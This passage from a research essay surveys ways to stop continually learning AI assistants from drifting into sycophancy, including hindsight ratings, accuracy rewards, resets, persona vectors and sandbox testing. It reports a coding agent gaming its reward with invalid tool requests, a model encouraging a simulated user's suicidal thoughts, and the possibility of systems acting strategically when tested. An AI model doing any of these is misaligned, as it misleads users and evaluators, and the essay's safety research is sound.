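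| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A live trial that collected only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these assistants. Hindsight also preserves most personalisation, since each customer still judges the product by their own needs. In the drift model, it would lower $c$ without shrinking the differences in $u_i$.

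The effect on sycophancy outside shopping was much smaller. On one benchmark, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the hindsight model 66.7%. Many conversations also have no later moment that reveals the truth, and the photographer, for example, may never find out whether a picture deserved its praise. Jackson and colleagues expect some feedback on Composer to become more like hindsight anyway, because users who leave an agent working for hours will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

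### Rewards for accuracy and rebalanced data

A separate reward for accuracy can outweigh the reward for approval. Meta used weights in a similar way to balance heart reactions against helpfulness and safety. If agreeing with a false claim earns 0.36 more points for approval and correcting it earns 1 more point for accuracy, correcting it earns the higher total reward once accuracy has a little over a quarter of the total weight. This method requires a way to check the answer, so an instance might become candid about tax deadlines but keep flattering people about their photographs.

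*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that needs no answer key. The model answers a multiple-choice question on its own, then is trained to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong option. The training uses the model's own fresh answers because older answers from a weaker model could reduce its abilities. The researchers measured how often the model picked a user's suggestion and, to check whether its abilities had suffered, how accurately it answered ordinary questions. The same training would teach an instance to ignore what its user likes if it were used on matters of taste.

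Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by subject, the validity of users' claims and users' openness to disagreement, and then reweighting it where answers should have corrected the user. The right weights differ between datasets. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Deleting the cases in which users rewarded agreement with false claims may not be enough, because a model could still learn from the many valid claims left in the data that agreement is good in general. The data also needs cases in which the preferred answer corrects the user. The team has not trained a model on rebalanced data.

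Deleting examples can create a new loophole. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples where Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

### Resets and renewed character training

A developer can regularly undo some of the signal's effects instead of changing the signal. The simplest way is to reset every instance to the release checkpoint. With a reset every seven steps, average flattery in the drift model never exceeds 1.04. But the resets also erase each instance's progress in learning what its user wants, when it is about halfway there. With stored memory, the developer can reset more selectively, for example by deleting a note that the photographer likes encouragement and keeping the one about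 their camera.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests renewing an instance's *character training* while it is in use. This training teaches a model the values and manner its developer intends. In the post's hypothetical example, modelled on Composer's cycle, an instance would receive a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment. Composer's own cycle includes no character training, and nobody appears to have tested the proposal on instances that learn from approval.

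In the drift model, frequent correction works better than rare correction. If one session every ten steps removes 90% of an instance's flattery, a typical instance's flattery climbs back to 1.35 before the next session. Ten sessions over the same ten steps, each removing about 21%, remove the same share in total, but flattery never rises above 0.70. Neither schedule eliminates flattery, because user approval keeps increasing it between sessions.

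The closest experiment is Kaczér and colleagues' test of mixing good examples into harmful training data. When they chose examples to which a misaligned model assigns especially low probability, adding 5% cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 94% on average. The model still learned the harmless tasks, but it gave harmful answers on the subject of its training about as often as without the good examples. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that even a large share of safety data had little effect in therapy-talk. Good examples may keep harmful behavior from spreading to new subjects without removing it where users reward it.

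### Measuring character inside the model

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by asking the model the same questions under an instruction to show the trait and under a contrasting instruction, then subtracting the second average activity from the first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several uses. A developer can measure activity along the direction before the model starts writing, to detect drift early. Subtracting the vector weakens the trait. Adding it during training can prevent the model from learning the trait, because the weights no longer need to move in that direction to fit the data.

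Kaczér and colleagues tested the last use with a vector for "evil". The vector reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 97% on average and didn't stop the model from learning harmless tasks from examples. In three of the four harmful subjects, the model also learned much less of the harmful behaviour it was trained on. However, the vector stopped the model from improving at maths through reinforcement learning, which is how many systems learn from approval. This training normally raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, or fell to 38% when the vector was stronger.

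In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested steering against sycophancy. They added ready-made vectors for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate to two finished models. They gave each model a user's view on a philosophical question and counted how often it chose the same view, so 50% would mean no tendency to follow the user. Before steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's view 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84%. The sceptic vector lowered Gemma's rate by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a vector built to counter sycophancy did. On average, the three role vectors had 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma's answer probabilities and 98% of its effect on Qwen's.

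Random vectors also made Qwen less sycophantic, so some of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any way. With the sceptic or judge vector, Qwen still gave the right answer to all 16 factual claims it was tested on, but Kelkar and colleagues did not test its general abilities. They also didn't test models that were learning from users.

A more selective method intervenes only when a model drifts from its usual persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three models playing up to 275 characters with their activity as ordinary assistants, and used the main difference as a scale to measure this drift. The models stayed near their usual persona during coding and practical questions, but drifted during emotional conversations and questions about their own nature. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to encourage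 a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range on the scale mitigated this. In general, the method reduced harmful answers without lowering the models' abilities.

This scale measures departure from the default persona, not sycophancy. Being supportive was among the traits closest to Llama's default, so an instance could become more flattering without appearing to drift. The limit would also interfere with users who want an assistant to play a character.

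### Testing whole trajectories

Testing the release checkpoint can't measure the average shift or the spread, because both are 0 at release. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies of a system learn in a sandbox before release. Simulated users would react to the copies' answers over many sessions, and at intervals the evaluators would pause learning and test each copy. They could also use the results to train a monitor that predicts, from an instance's current state and likely future conversations, how its behaviour will change after release.

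Some of the parts needed for such a test already exist. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes a simulator in which users' preferences change over time, with 155 sessions per user in its weekly version and 1,991 in its quarterly one, but it tests memory rather than sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* measures sycophancy by taking questions that a model answers correctly with no context and counting how many answers switch to the user's mistaken view once memory is added. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also checks whether an assistant uses memories when it should, which would reveal a fix that reduced sycophancy by ignoring the user.

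The sample of instances has to represent different tastes and levels of use, and be large enough to include rare cases. If 2% of users would teach an instance to encourage harm, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. A sample of about 150 brings that chance below 5%. Evaluators should report the average, the spread and the worst cases, after removing the noise of the test. For example, if instances' scores on a 100-question test average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3, so the real standard deviation between instances is about 4 (since $5^2 - 3^2 = 4^2$).

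Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Jackson and colleagues train on real interactions partly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that forecasts may fail if tiny differences between histories grow quickly, and that a system might behave strategically when it detects a test. Even many harmless sandbox runs can't prove that no harmful attractor exists, though a single run can reveal one.

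Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to prefer learning rules that make instances with similar histories converge, and to pause or roll back learning when forecasts become unreliable. In the drift model, an anchor with $\lambda = 0.1$ speeds up convergence, shrinking the gap between two instances with the same target by 20% per step instead of 10%. The average and spread across instances may be predictable even if individual instances are not, much as climate is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

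### When users want warmth and agreement

A defender of personalisation can reply that many people want a warm assistant, and that a developer has no business training the warmth out of it. The reply is right for much of what users like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept valid claims, genuine preferences, and experiences that deserve acknowledgement as good reasons to agree. They put claims based on faith or values in a separate category instead of marking them true or false.

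Other researchers define sycophancy differently. One benchmark in *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures *social sycophancy*, or excessive protection of the user's self-image. It scores whether an answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing, and it doesn't require a correct answer for comparison. An instance that learned to comfort a grieving user could score as more sycophantic on this benchmark without endorsing any false claims.

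Users can also mistake comfort for endorsement. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, cites reports of people whose beliefs were increasingly detached from reality and who took ordinary supportive language as confirmation. The same sentence could be kind to one user and harmful to another, so a single limit on warmth would be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

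*PersistBench* offers a narrower test, which is whether the right answer to a question should depend on the user's beliefs. By this standard, the photographer's instance can praise holiday pictures as warmly as the photographer likes, but it shouldn't change its estimate of the odds of earning a living from photography to suit their hopes. The test is harder to apply when the photographer asks whether a portfolio is good enough to justify leaving a job, because part of the answer is a matter of taste and the photographer may have told the instance months ago to stop criticising their work.
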